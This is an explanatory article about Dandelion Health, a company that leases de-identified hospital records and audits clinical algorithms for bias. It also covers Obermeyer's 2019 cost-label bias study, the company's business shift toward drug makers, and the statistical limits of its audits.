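# Dandelion Health: Ziad Obermeyer's company for hospital data and the independent testing of clinical algorithms

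## Why Obermeyer co-founded a health data company

Dandelion Health is a for-profit American company that gathers patient records from several large health systems (organisations that run hospitals and clinics), removes the identifying details and leases access to the records. Its customers use them to build and test clinical algorithms, which take patient data, such as a heart tracing or a scan, and predict a diagnosis, a risk or a test result. The company also runs other developers' algorithms on its records to check whether they perform worse for some groups of patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of its four co-founders, and much of the case for the company comes from his academic work.

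### The founders and the founding date

Obermeyer is a professor at Berkeley's School of Public Health, where he studies how machine learning can improve medical decisions. He previously taught at Harvard Medical School and still practises emergency medicine. NBER's *Featured Researcher* (2024) lists the Tséhootsooí Medical Center in the Navajo Nation among the places he practises. He is Dandelion's chief scientific officer, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Sanford Health, Sharp HealthCare Join Clinical AI Development Collaboration*, though the conference organiser PMWC lists him as chief scientist.

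Sendhil Mullainathan, Obermeyer's co-author on the research described below, was a professor of computation and behavioral science at the University of Chicago when the two published their case for the company. The other founders came from the business side of health care. Elliott Green, the chief executive, had worked at the New York insurer Oscar Health. Niyum Gandhi had been an executive at the Mount Sinai Health System, and by March 2024 he was chief financial officer of another hospital group, Mass General Brigham. *Five Health Systems Picking Dandelion Health To Advance Clinical AI* (Borfitz, 2024) reports that radiology companies were approaching both Green and Gandhi for hospital data in 2020, and that the two men met Obermeyer and Mullainathan afterwards.

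Dandelion's own accounts of its founding differ by a year. Dandelion Health's *Validating AI for Impact* dates the founding to 2019, after Obermeyer and Mullainathan published a study of racial bias in a health care algorithm. *Science* published that study on 25 October 2019, which would leave about two months for starting a company. In another Dandelion post, a co-founder writes that he joined the other three in 2020. He names them, so he must be Green. Borfitz's account of the introductions fits the later date, and so does her description of Dandelion as four years old in March 2024. The company therefore probably began in 2020. Its first two health systems, Sanford Health in South Dakota and Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, joined later.

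Mullainathan and Obermeyer disclose in their book chapter *Health Data Platforms* (2024) that they "hold substantial equity stakes" in Dandelion, but they don't give the size. They argue in the chapter that a lack of accessible data holds clinical algorithms back. Dandelion makes its money by supplying such data, so they have a financial interest in both their account of the problem and its solution.

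### The 2019 study of a biased algorithm

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and they use algorithms to decide whom to enrol. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Borfitz identifies its developer as Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score were enrolled automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in a given year. Cost was its label, the recorded quantity that an algorithm learns to predict or that a tester scores it against.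 It was also a proxy label, because it stood in for illness, which was what the health systems cared about. In a 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, Obermeyer said this shortcut was appealing because no data set has a variable called "get sick", and cost is one simple number.

The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and his colleagues suggest that the likely reasons are poorer access to care, and mistrust and bias in dealings with doctors. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and his colleagues simulated a fairer list by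 replacing healthier White patients just above the enrolment cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically enrolled rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to the label by training three new algorithms in the same way, each with a different label. They used two-thirds of their sample for training and kept the remaining third as held-out data, meaning records not used in training. Validating an algorithm means measuring how well its predictions match the recorded outcomes in such data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The original algorithm's manufacturer then repeated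 the main analysis on almost 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the sample, input variables and training process unchanged.

Dandelion Health describes the finding differently. In its post, the company concludes that bias "comes down to choosing the right training data", then discusses populations that such data represent poorly. The phrase is not strictly wrong, because a label is part of the training data. But the study traced the bias to the use of cost as the label, not to under-representation. An algorithm trained on more patients, or a more diverse set of them, would have reproduced the bias if it still predicted cost. Green gave a similarly loose account to the trade publication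 Inside Precision Medicine, saying the paper was about the bias that follows when AI lacks "exceptional data".

The need for hospital records is a sounder link between the study and a data company. Cost is a convenient label because insurance claims already record it, whereas better labels need blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which are in hospital records. Outsiders need the same records to catch a bad label, and Obermeyer and his coauthors could do so only because they had both the algorithm's scores and data on the same patients' later health. Obermeyer made this connection himself in the Commonwealth Fund interview, where he said that algorithms are hard both to build and to audit "because it's so hard to get data."

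### The argument that data are the bottleneck

Mullainathan and Obermeyer wrote *Health Data Platforms* for a conference in September 2022. They were puzzled that they saw few clinical algorithms in use in hospitals, even though American medicine has money, able people, vast stores of data and well-known errors of judgment. Their test case is their own algorithm, which helps emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack (a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart).

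Doctors can't tell from symptoms alone whether a patient has a blockage, since acid reflux or a pinched nerve can also cause chest pain. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, can suggest a blockage but not confirm it. For confirmation, doctors rely on cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure that they order either immediately or after a cheaper stress test. Testing a patient who is sure to test negative is a waste, so a doctor who decides whom to test is in effect predicting who has a blockage. An algorithm can make the same prediction from the patient's record, and researchers can then compare its predictions with the doctor's decisions.

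Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained such an algorithm on records from a large academic medical center and calculated what the tests there cost per year of life gained. The average was $89,714, which looks like good value in the United States, where a year of life is commonly valued at $100,000 to $150,000. But the cost varied widely with patients' predicted risk, from $1,352,466 per life-year in the lowest-risk group to $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. They conclude that, at a threshold of $150,000 per life-year, doctors should have skipped 62 percent of the tests they ordered.

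They also found that doctors tested too few high-risk patients. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, doctors tested only 38.3 percent. Of the untested patients in this group, 15.6 percent had a major cardiac event within 30 days, a rate at which clinical guidelines call for a test. This suggests that the doctors were not simply responding to reassuring signs that the records leave out. They also compared emergency shifts, because doctors test more people on some shifts than on others for reasons unrelated to the patients. High-risk patients who arrived during a high-testing shift were less likely to die, by 2.5 percentage points, or about a third. For patients as a whole, extra testing made no measurable difference. The comparison of shifts is the better evidence, because it compares similar patients and does not depend on guesses about why a doctor left someone untested.

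If these results hold, the algorithm could save both money and lives, but hospitals do not yet use tools of this kind. Mullainathan and Obermeyer doubt that the main obstacle is payment, regulation or the resistance of doctors, which commentators usually blame.

On payment, they imagine a hospital that cares only about profit. A hospital paid for each service will want to find the high-risk patients it now misses, because those patients go on to need lucrative procedures. A hospital paid a fixed sum per patient will want to drop the useless tests. Both have a reason to install the algorithm, but it is less clear that either has a reason to follow all of its advice, since the first still earns something from a needless test and the second must pay to treat each heart attack it finds. On regulation, they note that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved hundreds of software and AI devices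 over the preceding decade, so its rules cannot be what stops hospitals. They also report, from their own work on a randomised trial, that physicians are eager for such help once data have convinced them that it works. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that the trial took place at Providence, a health system on the West Coast. The claim about physicians carries less weight than the other two points because it is the impression of two people introducing their own tool in one health system.

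Obermeyer and his coauthor instead point to the difficulty of getting usable data, which they had experienced themselves. Their heart attack study took more than eight years, and they attribute much of that time to getting and preparing the data. They had to find out where the hospital kept its records, extract them and clean them. The ECGs existed only as pictures in PDF files, so the team wrote code to turn them back into numbers. They were lucky to have access at all, because although both men were on the faculty of the same university, only one was on paper an employee of its affiliated hospital, and only he could see the data. Any analyst they wanted to bring in also had to become a hospital employee, paid from grant money that the hospital held. In a footnote, they concede that an honest history of the project would put more of the blame for the delay on themselves.

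One slow project cannot show that data are the largest barrier everywhere. Papyan, Donoho and Donoho, a mathematician, a neurosurgeon and a statistician, partly agree with the claim in their published reply, *Comment on "Health Data Platforms"* (2024). They count getting data out of hospitals and getting a finished algorithm into use as the two largest challenges. Obermeyer's own example fits this view. He and his co-authors had built their algorithm and published the results, but in 2023 he was still rebuilding it inside Providence's systems to learn whether it would help real patients.

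### Two remedies: Nightingale and Dandelion

People most often cite privacy as the reason for keeping hospital data closed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think it cannot be the only reason, because technical solutions exist. Hospitals can release de-identified data, which are patient records with names and other identifying details removed to a legal standard, and can confine researchers to a secure cloud system. The two argue that hospitals lack an incentive to open their data. They call open data a classic public good. Many people can use the same data set without using it up, and the gains go to future patients, other hospitals and industry, while the hospital that opens its records bears the expense and the risk. Each hospital does better by waiting for another to go first, so the market supplies too little open data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say that society loses because fewer people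 work on medical problems, and because those who do have access tend to study the patients of well-funded academic hospitals.

The two men's first remedy, Nightingale Open Science, relies on philanthropy, the usual way to pay for a public good. The nonprofit helps health systems build data sets and then opens them, de-identified, to researchers around the world. It started in December 2021 with $6 million, according to Tech Brew's *A 40 terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* (2022). A key backer was Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Several hundred researchers signed up within about two months. Nightingale's partners include an academic medical center and a much poorer county hospital system in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the largest hospital in Taiwan.

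Nightingale concentrates on ECGs, X-rays, scans and tissue images, and links each to what later happened to the patient. The founders chose images because a diagnosis or a note records something a doctor has already noticed, whereas an image may contain signs that doctors overlook. Linking images to outcomes also provides a label that does not depend on anyone's reading of the image, which applies the lesson of the 2019 study. Papyan and colleagues admire the design but think it incomplete. They argue that shared data sets drove progress in fields such as face and speech recognition because researchers competed on them for prizes or prestige, and that Nightingale offered no comparable reward. They also wanted cheaper computing than Nightingale's dollar an hour for a graphics processor, and large sets of unlabelled data, from which newer methods can learn.

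Dandelion, the second remedy, serves companies that want to turn algorithms into products. These companies can pay for data, so the public-good argument does not explain why this market failed too, and the authors admit that the failure is surprising. They blame the design of the existing ventures. Groups of hospitals that pool their records mostly sell analysis to drug companies, and their data usually lack images and waveforms. Academic medical centers negotiate slowly and treat unusual patients. Technology companies buy medical data to keep for themselves. Dandelion instead signs up a few large health systems, takes in every kind of record they produce, and leases access to any developer whose project passes review. It also tests other people's algorithms for free, which Obermeyer has described as "almost like a public service".

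In the chapter, the founders say the platform exists "exclusively for AI innovators" and criticize rival ventures for seeking drug company budgets. By March 2024, Dandelion was moving towards the same customers. Green told Borfitz that he expected its clients to include pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, and the company had just launched a library of patient data on GLP-1 drugs, which are diabetes and weight-loss medicines such as Ozempic.

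## How hospital records become a data set that developers can lease

Dandelion gets its records from a consortium of health systems. When the company announced its platform in August 2022, the only members were Sharp HealthCare and Sanford Health. According to Sanford Health's *Sanford partners with Dandelion, Sharp on new data platform* (2022), two-thirds of Sanford's patients live in rural areas, and the plan was for five large systems covering urban and rural areas in different regions. The third member was Texas Health Resources, which treats more patients in North Texas than any other provider.

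Dandelion has been slower to fill the last two places. In March 2024 Green told Borfitz that two more systems would join that year, bringing the total to 15 to 20 million patient records. With three members Dandelion had more than 10 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Dandelion Health launches AI marketplace for model validation, use in clinical trials*. The fourth member joined only in October 2025, when Montefiore Einstein (2025), a ten-hospital system in New York, announced the partnership, and there is no public sign of a fifth. In May 2026 Dandelion Health (2026) reported 73 hospitals and more than 15 million patients, which met the lower end of its target, but late. Montefiore Einstein treats over 5 million people a year, so it probably accounts for much of the growth. It also calls itself a leader in academic medicine, although Dandelion's first three members were all non-academic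 and its founders had faulted academic centers for their unusual patients.

### Getting the data out of the hospital

Tables of diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs are fairly easy to collect because a few large software vendors have standardised them. Images and waveforms are harder to collect. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe hospitals whose scans and heart tracings sit in several vendors' storage systems, under contracts that charge the hospital a high fee for each of its own images it retrieves. Many hospitals also delete or overwrite old files because they think they are short of space. Green told Fierce Healthcare that the company had spent three to four years finding these files and building the connections to extract them.

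The data set includes insurance claims, doctors' notes, radiology and pathology images, and tracings of heart and brain activity, all from the same patients. In March 2024 it held more than three million ECGs and hundreds of thousands of echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. By May 2026 it held over eight petabytes, or eight million gigabytes.

### Removing patients' identities

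American hospitals can't freely share records that identify patients. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what they may do with such records, but it no longer applies once the hospital has de-identified them. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the federal Department of Health and Human Services, explains the two legal routes:

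- Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most geographic detail below the level of a state, and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.
- Expert Determination relies on judgment. A person with the right statistical training analyses the data, concludes that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and documents how they reached that conclusion.

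Dandelion de-identifies records through Expert Determination, which lets it keep more information about dates than Safe Harbor would. A researcher who wants to know whether an ECG predicted a heart attack must know which came first, but Safe Harbor leaves only the year. Dandelion instead moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which hides the true dates but keeps their order and spacing. Obermeyer would like the government to change its Safe Harbor guidance.

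Dandelion removes identifying details from patient data before the data leave the hospital, using software that runs in a cloud account that belongs to the hospital and has no internet connection. ZenML's *Healthcare NLP Pipeline for HIPAA-Compliant Patient Data De-identification* (2023), a summary of a talk by Dandelion's head of engineering, gives the most detailed account. Tables are simple because the software can delete or alter whole columns. Free-text notes are harder because identifying details can turn up in unexpected places, such as a surname in a page footer or a birth date in a makeshift table far from its heading.

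Staff therefore sort the notes by type and risk first, and strip out headers, footers and embedded tables. Language software then looks for the remaining identifying words, and the system replaces each one it finds with a similar word, so "Bob" might become "Aaron". If the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. According to the talk, this replacement raises the effective rate of a process that catches 95 percent of identifiers to above 99 percent. At least two trained analysts check each document in a sample by hand. Staff from both Dandelion and the hospital must approve the result before the data move on. If either side finds a problem, the team starts again from the raw records.

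Removing too much can also expose a patient. Suppose the software misreads a laboratory range written "1-2" as a date and shifts it to "1-5". Anyone who knows the normal range can work out how far the software shifted that patient's dates and recover all the real ones.

Dandelion also tokenises the records, replacing whatever identifies a patient, such as a record number, with a code called a token. Each patient keeps the same token, so a researcher can connect an ECG from one year to a stroke three years later without learning who the patient is. HHS allows a hospital to keep a code that leads back to the patient, as long as the hospital does not build the code from personal details or reveal how to reverse it.

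### Leasing, revenue and review

After approval, Dandelion copies the de-identified data into its own cloud storage and converts them into one common format. It can ask the hospitals when something is unclear. Green gave the example of the word "discharge", which can mean that a patient went home or only moved from the emergency room to a ward.

Customers lease access to the data in an encrypted cloud that auditors have certified under SOC 2, a standard for how service companies protect information. Dandelion Health's *Our Ethics Statement* promises that customers can never own, download or copy the records, and that data never leave the Dandelion environment without the explicit permission of the health systems that supplied them. The second promise covers Dandelion's cloud and not the hospitals' computers, which the de-identified copies have already left.

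The health systems still own their data, take a share of the leasing revenue, and get their own records back in clean, structured form. In return, after Dandelion has reviewed each proposed use internally, they review the client's request to judge whether the product would help patients and care providers. This gives hospitals more control than an outright sale would, but Dandelion and the hospitals both earn money when they approve a project, and patients have no part in the review as Dandelion describes it.

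Mullainathan and Obermeyer base these rules on the Belmont principles, which an American commission drew up in the 1970s for research on human subjects. They list the principles as protecting privacy, doing more good than harm, and justice. Dandelion relies on de-identification to protect privacy. For the second principle, it accepts only products meant to improve care, and for the third, it asks that products reduce inequities between patients. The founders argue that records sitting unused on hospital servers help nobody, so the possible benefit of using them justifies a small and well-guarded risk. Their version of the first principle is narrower than the original. The Belmont Report calls it respect for persons, and in practice it mainly requires informed consent. Dandelion's model does not depend on patients' consent, and the Privacy Rule does not require it, because de-identified records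 fall outside the rule.

### The GLP-1 library and the Pheiron study

Dandelion's work on GLP-1 drugs is an example of how customers can use the data. These drugs treat diabetes and obesity, and their makers want to know what else they do. Dandelion formally launched its GLP-1 library on 14 May 2024, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, with records from the three health systems then in its consortium.

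That September the company released a study to show how the library might be used. The study started from SELECT, a large randomised trial of the GLP-1 drug semaglutide in people who were overweight and had heart disease but not diabetes. The drug cut major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by 20 percent over about 40 months. Prakash, Coleman and Steinfeldt, in *Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, asked whether people without existing heart disease might benefit too. A conventional trial would need a very large number of these patients, because few of them have a heart attack in any given year.

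The authors, from Dandelion and the German company Pheiron, avoided the wait by measuring predicted risk instead of actual events. Pheiron had built an algorithm that reads an ECG and scores the patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke. They first tested it on 100,000 ECGs from Dandelion patients outside the main study. Just under 2 percent of these patients later had a heart attack, and a similar share had a stroke. When a random patient who later had a heart attack was compared with a random patient who did not, the algorithm gave the first a higher risk 81 percent of the time. For stroke the figure was 75 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

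They then selected 20,795 patients by SELECT's criteria, but no longer required existing heart disease. Only 345 of these patients had an order for a GLP-1 drug. Of those 345, 17 percent were 65 or older, compared with 44 percent of the other patients, and more than half had a body mass index of at least 40, compared with 13 percent of the others. To correct for these differences, they counted some patients more heavily than others, so that the two groups matched more closely on recorded traits.

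In this analysis, each year on the drugs was associated with a 4 percent lower risk score for heart attack and a 3.6 percent lower score for stroke. The groups differed significantly after 1.7 years, and by three years the gap in absolute risk scores was 15 to 20 percent. Prakash and colleagues note that this is close to SELECT's 20 percent. They estimate that 44 million Americans could benefit, with about 17,300 fewer heart attacks and 16,700 fewer strokes a year. This would save $490 million a year in treatment, or about $11 for each person treated, not counting the cost of the drugs.

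The evidence is much weaker than the match with SELECT suggests. SELECT counted heart attacks and strokes, while this study measured changes in an algorithm's score. The test on 100,000 ECGs showed that the score can rank patients by risk, but not that heart attacks fall by the same proportion when a drug lowers the score. The result also depended on the method. A comparison of patients' ECGs before and after they started treatment was statistically significant. When the researchers matched each treated patient with similar untreated ones, or left out the weighting, the estimates were in the same direction but no longer significant. They also had no pharmacy data, so they could not tell whether patients had collected the drugs. And because the main analysis mixed people with and without existing heart disease, it can't show by itself that the drugs protect people without it.

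The study does show how quickly a company can work once the data are in place. Fierce Healthcare reported that it took six weeks and put the number of patients at 4 million, although the drug comparison used fewer than 21,000. Dandelion presented the study as the proof of concept for a new marketplace, where drug companies can pick an outside developer's algorithm and run it on Dandelion's records. Green gave the example of a company that wants to know whether its heart failure drug also affects blood pressure. The company could use an algorithm that detects high blood pressure from ECGs to look for an effect in patients who already take the drug. Green accepted that such a study can't yet win FDA clearance but thought it could run alongside a trial.

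### From AI developers to drug companies

The marketplace is hard to reconcile with the founders' claim to serve only AI innovators. That claim was doubtful from the start, because the launch announcement of August 2022 offered the data to "healthcare and life sciences companies" and listed drug development among the uses. Mullainathan and Obermeyer presented their chapter the following month.

Drug companies have since become the main market. Dandelion Health's *Life Sciences Solutions* helps them design trials, find new uses for existing drugs, compare a drug with its competitors and persuade insurers to pay for it. In May 2026, when the company announced $14 million in new investment, it called itself "the clinical intelligence platform for life sciences". One of the three products it described tests algorithms, and the other two help drug companies plan trials and produce evidence. In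 a simulated trial with an unnamed large drug company, Dandelion projected savings of up to $84 million and 11 months.

Some of this work also fits poorly with the ethics statement, which says Dandelion leases data only for developing AI products that improve patient care. A study that helps a drug maker negotiate with insurers is not obviously an AI product. The company offers to speed up trial recruitment by tracing records back to the health systems they came from. The law permits this if the hospital holds the key linking records to patients and contacts the patients itself, but patients may be surprised that a de-identified record can lead to an invitation to join a trial.

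Dandelion now competes for drug company budgets with the rivals its founders criticised. But unlike them, it keeps images and waveforms, such as the ECGs that the Pheiron study required.

### What other researchers asked of the platform

In one of the replies to the founders' chapter, Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, agrees that data platforms save researchers years of negotiation, but she warns that their business models rely on locking participants in (Gichoya 2024). The platforms don't work with one another, and their owners are start-ups, which often fail. The hospitals have some protection, because they keep their original records and would lose only the pipeline and the income. Developers are more exposed, because they can't download the data. That rule protects patients, but it also stops developers from taking the data elsewhere if Dandelion raises its prices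 or closes.

Gichoya also cites a continuing debate over whether anyone can fully anonymise health data, and says that fear of breaches and penalties makes hospitals reluctant to share it. In its official guidance, HHS accepts that the risk of identification after proper de-identification is very small but "not zero". The founders note that someone could reconstruct a face from a scan of the head. Dandelion's closed cloud limits what a customer could do with such a scan, but patients' privacy then depends on the company's security as well as on de-identification.

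Her third objection is that hospital records leave out many young and healthy people, because hospitals mostly record people when they are ill. Smartwatches and similar devices collect readings from the young and healthy all the time. Obermeyer replied that device makers have data the platforms lack, but that these data are of limited use because nobody has linked them to what later happened to the wearers. A watch company may detect an irregular heartbeat and never learn how the hospital treated it. Gichoya agreed that this was true for now but expected device makers to buy clinical data and make the link themselves. Until someone does, an algorithm trained on hospital records may be less reliable for people who rarely see a doctor.

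Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin (2024), two researchers at OpenAI, welcomed Dandelion and Nightingale as sources of the specialised data that language models need. They also asked both projects for data on what models do once hospitals use them, including their effects on the quality and fairness of care. Papyan and colleagues similarly wanted Nightingale to collect feedback from algorithms in use. Records from before a hospital installs an algorithm can't supply this, because they don't show how doctors respond to its advice. Dandelion could gather some of this data, since it regularly refreshes its records, but its hospitals would also have to record which patients an algorithm flagged and what the doctors then did.

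## How the free algorithm audit worked and what it found

In June 2023 Dandelion Health announced a free service for testing other developers' algorithms. Green's reason was that an algorithm trained on patients from Cambridge or Palo Alto can do much worse in another region, in another kind of hospital or with a different racial mix of patients. Few developers have the records to check this. Dandelion offered to test their algorithms on its own records, both overall and by patient group. Testing by group is called a bias audit.

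### Funders, scope and current status

Fox reports in *Dandelion Health launches pilot to evaluate AI performance and potential bias* that Dandelion put Obermeyer and Mullainathan in charge of the programme. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for it through an $85 million initiative to improve medical diagnosis, which also supported Nightingale. Cosby, Wang and Yang, who ran the initiative, give a history of it in *The role of philanthropy in advancing diagnostic excellence* (2025).

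The pilot opened on 15 July 2023 for an initial three months and accepted only algorithms that read ECGs. Such algorithms are used to predict irregular heart rhythms, laboratory results or the findings of more expensive tests such as echocardiograms. Dandelion later extended the service to algorithms that read chest CT scans.

At first the audit compared patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. In February 2024 The SCAN Foundation, a charity concerned with older adults, agreed to support three further comparisons based on the patient's home zip code: its median income, whether it is urban or rural, and its score on the social vulnerability index, which estimates how badly a disaster would affect a community. A poor patient in a wealthy zip code counts as wealthy, so the audit may understate differences between rich and poor patients.

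The expanded service was to be free for most users, with a premium option for larger organisations. By then, Dandelion was also validating algorithms as part of its ordinary business. Borfitz reported in March 2024 that the company had a customer for testing an algorithm that predicts heart failure.

It is unclear whether the free service still runs. Dandelion's website still offered it in November 2025, but the page may have been out of date, because it named only three health systems and Montefiore Einstein had become the fourth a month earlier. Cosby and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the Moore Foundation's initiative had ended. They described Dandelion's service as "piloted" but did not say that it had closed.

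### The steps of an audit

An audit had six steps, according to Dandelion Health's *Free Public Service for Algorithm Audits* and Fox:

1. The developer signed a contract that protected its intellectual property. It needed the legal right to submit the algorithm.
2. The developer prepared the algorithm using sample data from Dandelion, added about ten lines of code from a template, and sealed it in a container. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, so Dandelion could use the algorithm without seeing how it worked.
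3. The developer chose outcome labels from a menu, and said how it wanted Dandelion to measure performance. Some labels came from a cardiologist's reading of the ECG and others from the patient's electronic medical record.
4. Dandelion ran the algorithm on about 500,000 held-out records.
5. Dandelion emailed a confidential report to a person whom the developer had named.
6. An automated process deleted the container 30 days after Dandelion completed the report.

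Developers brought their algorithms to Dandelion's data, so the company did not have to send half a million patient records to each of them. Most of the algorithms had not been trained on these records, because the hospitals had not released them before. The exception would be an algorithm that a customer had trained on data leased from Dandelion. To test it fairly, the company would have to use records that the customer had never leased.

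### How an average can hide a gap

Two common measures of performance are sensitivity and AUC. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the algorithm flags. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the algorithm scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and the 81 percent for Pheiron's heart attack score was an AUC of 0.81.

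AUC depends only on how the algorithm ranks patients, while sensitivity also depends on the score at which it starts to flag them. An algorithm can therefore have the same AUC in two groups and still miss more sick patients in one of them, if it gives everyone in that group lower scores.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 urban and 100 rural patients who all have heart failure, the algorithm flags 80 of the urban patients and 70 of the rural ones. Its overall sensitivity of 75 percent doesn't show that it misses 30 rural patients but only 20 urban ones.

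The gap of 10 percentage points could still be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), which is about 0.061, or 6.1 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2 to 22 points. This includes zero, so the algorithm may work equally well for both groups. With 1,000 sick patients in each group and the same sensitivities, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

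The precision of a comparison like this depends on the number of sick patients in each group, which can be small even when the audit uses 500,000 records. If one record in a thousand belongs to a patient with the condition, the audit has 500 cases. Dandelion divides patients into ten income bands, so each would have about 50 cases. The confidence interval for a 10-point gap between two bands would then run from about −7 to 27 points.

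Making many comparisons creates the opposite risk, of seeing bias where there is none. Dandelion uses ten bands for income and ten for social vulnerability. If an auditor compared each band with all other patients and used the usual 5 percent threshold, about one of the 20 comparisons would look significant by chance, even for a fair algorithm.

### What Dandelion reported

After about a year of work with the SCAN Foundation, Dandelion Health wrote that biased algorithms were "the exception, not the rule". Most of the algorithms showed drastic bias on few or none of its measures. The statistically significant differences it found were often too small to matter clinically. This is plausible, because large samples make small gaps detectable. With 10,000 sick patients per group, even the difference between 80 and 78 percent sensitivity would be statistically significant. But Dandelion did not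 say how many algorithms it had tested or how large a gap it would consider clinically important.

Its most detailed example is an ECG algorithm that did well overall but poorly on tracings from one small community hospital. The cause was the hospital's equipment, though Dandelion first looked for an explanation in its mix of patients. An ECG machine records the heart's voltage many times a second, and the developer had trained the algorithm on tracings from modern machines that take 500 or 1,000 readings a second. The hospital had a number of older machines that take 250. A ten-second tracing would have 2,500 readings on an older machine and 5,000 or 10,000 on a modern one.

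The case is useful because it identifies a cause that a developer can fix. It also shows why breaking results down by patient group is only a first step. A comparison by income or race might have revealed that the algorithm did worse for this hospital's patients, but not why. Adding more rural patients to the training data would not have fixed the fault if their hospitals also had modern machines.

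Dandelion then reports that "the algorithm" performed 12 percent worse in rural patients than in urban ones. This appears to be the same algorithm. If so, the old machines may account for some of the gap. But Dandelion does not name the measure, so the figure is hard to interpret. If the algorithm caught 80 percent of urban cases, "12 percent worse" could mean that it caught 68 percent of rural cases (12 points fewer) or about 70 percent (12 percent fewer). It could also mean that the AUC fell from, for example, 0.90 to 0.79. Dandelion also did not publish the number of rural cases, so readers cannot judge whether the gap could be chance.

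In March 2025 Dandelion Health (2025) released *Equity in Medical AI*, a report on its audits of ECG algorithms, with funding from the SCAN Foundation. Many of the algorithms performed worse for patients over 65, and those trained on urban data often performed worse in rural settings. Bias linked to income or social vulnerability was less common. The press release and the web summary, Dandelion Health's *Dandelion Releases Report on AI Bias and Health Equity*, give no sample sizes, performance scores or number of algorithms audited. Dandelion offers the full report through a download form.

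The report seems to conflict with the earlier claim that bias is the exception. Both could be true if most algorithms do worse for only one or two groups, and older patients are often one of them. But heart disease mainly affects older people, so a heart algorithm that does worse for patients over 65 does worse for many of the people who need it.

Dandelion blames gaps in the training data for the weaker results in older patients, but the group's narrower age range could also explain them. Across all adults, an algorithm can separate sick from healthy patients partly by picking up signs of age in the ECG, because young people rarely have heart disease. Among patients who are all over 65, age helps much less. The AUC can therefore be lower in this group even if the training data included plenty of older patients, and adding more of them would not necessarily raise it.

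The company also says these weaknesses lead to "misdiagnoses and delayed care". Its audits could not show this because they used past records. In his testimony to a congressional committee, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) accepts that only a randomised trial can show how an algorithm affects patients' health.

### Volunteers and private results

Outsiders cannot check the claim that bias is rare. Dandelion promised never to name the participants, and it gave each report only to the developer, who could choose whether to publish the results. The developers were also volunteers. Those who had already worked on fairness may have been more willing to apply, which would make bias look rarer than it is in the market as a whole. Others may have applied because they suspected a problem, which would have the opposite effect. The public information does not show which kind was more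 common.

Keeping results confidential made developers more willing to submit their algorithms, and it fit Dandelion's stated aim of giving them insight into their own products. But it gave hospitals little help in choosing between products. A hospital with 250 Hz machines can't learn from Dandelion which algorithm failed on them, or whether its developer fixed the fault. STAT's *Amid the AI gold rush, a new company forms to vet models*, published when the service launched, noted that it is often difficult to compare such products head to head. Private reports don't make this easier, and a developer can advertise only its good results.

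Dandelion has a commercial interest in the results too. Its marketplace offers drug companies algorithms it has validated, so Dandelion can later sell an algorithm that passes. Green told Fierce Healthcare that developers benefit because "without validation, you can't prove that it does what it says". There is no evidence that this interest influenced an audit, but a hospital that relied on an audit would have to trust Dandelion's judgment of which gaps matter.

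Mayo Clinic, a large academic hospital group based in Minnesota, offers a similar test called Platform_Validate. Its Mayo Clinic Platform division tests algorithms on records from more than 10 million patients of Mayo and its partners. The test measures sensitivity, bias and specificity, which is the share of healthy patients whom the algorithm correctly leaves unflagged. It groups patients somewhat differently than Dandelion does, using categories such as family history, menopause and obesity, according to MedTech Dive. The analysis can take two to three weeks.

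Mayo directs interested developers to its sales team and does not advertise the test as free. It lets developers publicise their scores and, in its marketing, encourages them to use the report to win customers' trust. This may make more results public than Dandelion's service did, but developers with poor scores can still keep them private.

### When the label is the problem

An algorithm can also pass the audit while treating one group unfairly, because the developer chooses the label. Dandelion Health tells developers, "Ground truth is defined by you." The audit measures whether the algorithm predicts that label equally well for every group, but not whether the label means the same thing in every group. In 2019, Obermeyer and his colleagues found an algorithm whose label meant different things in different groups, because it used cost to stand in for illness.

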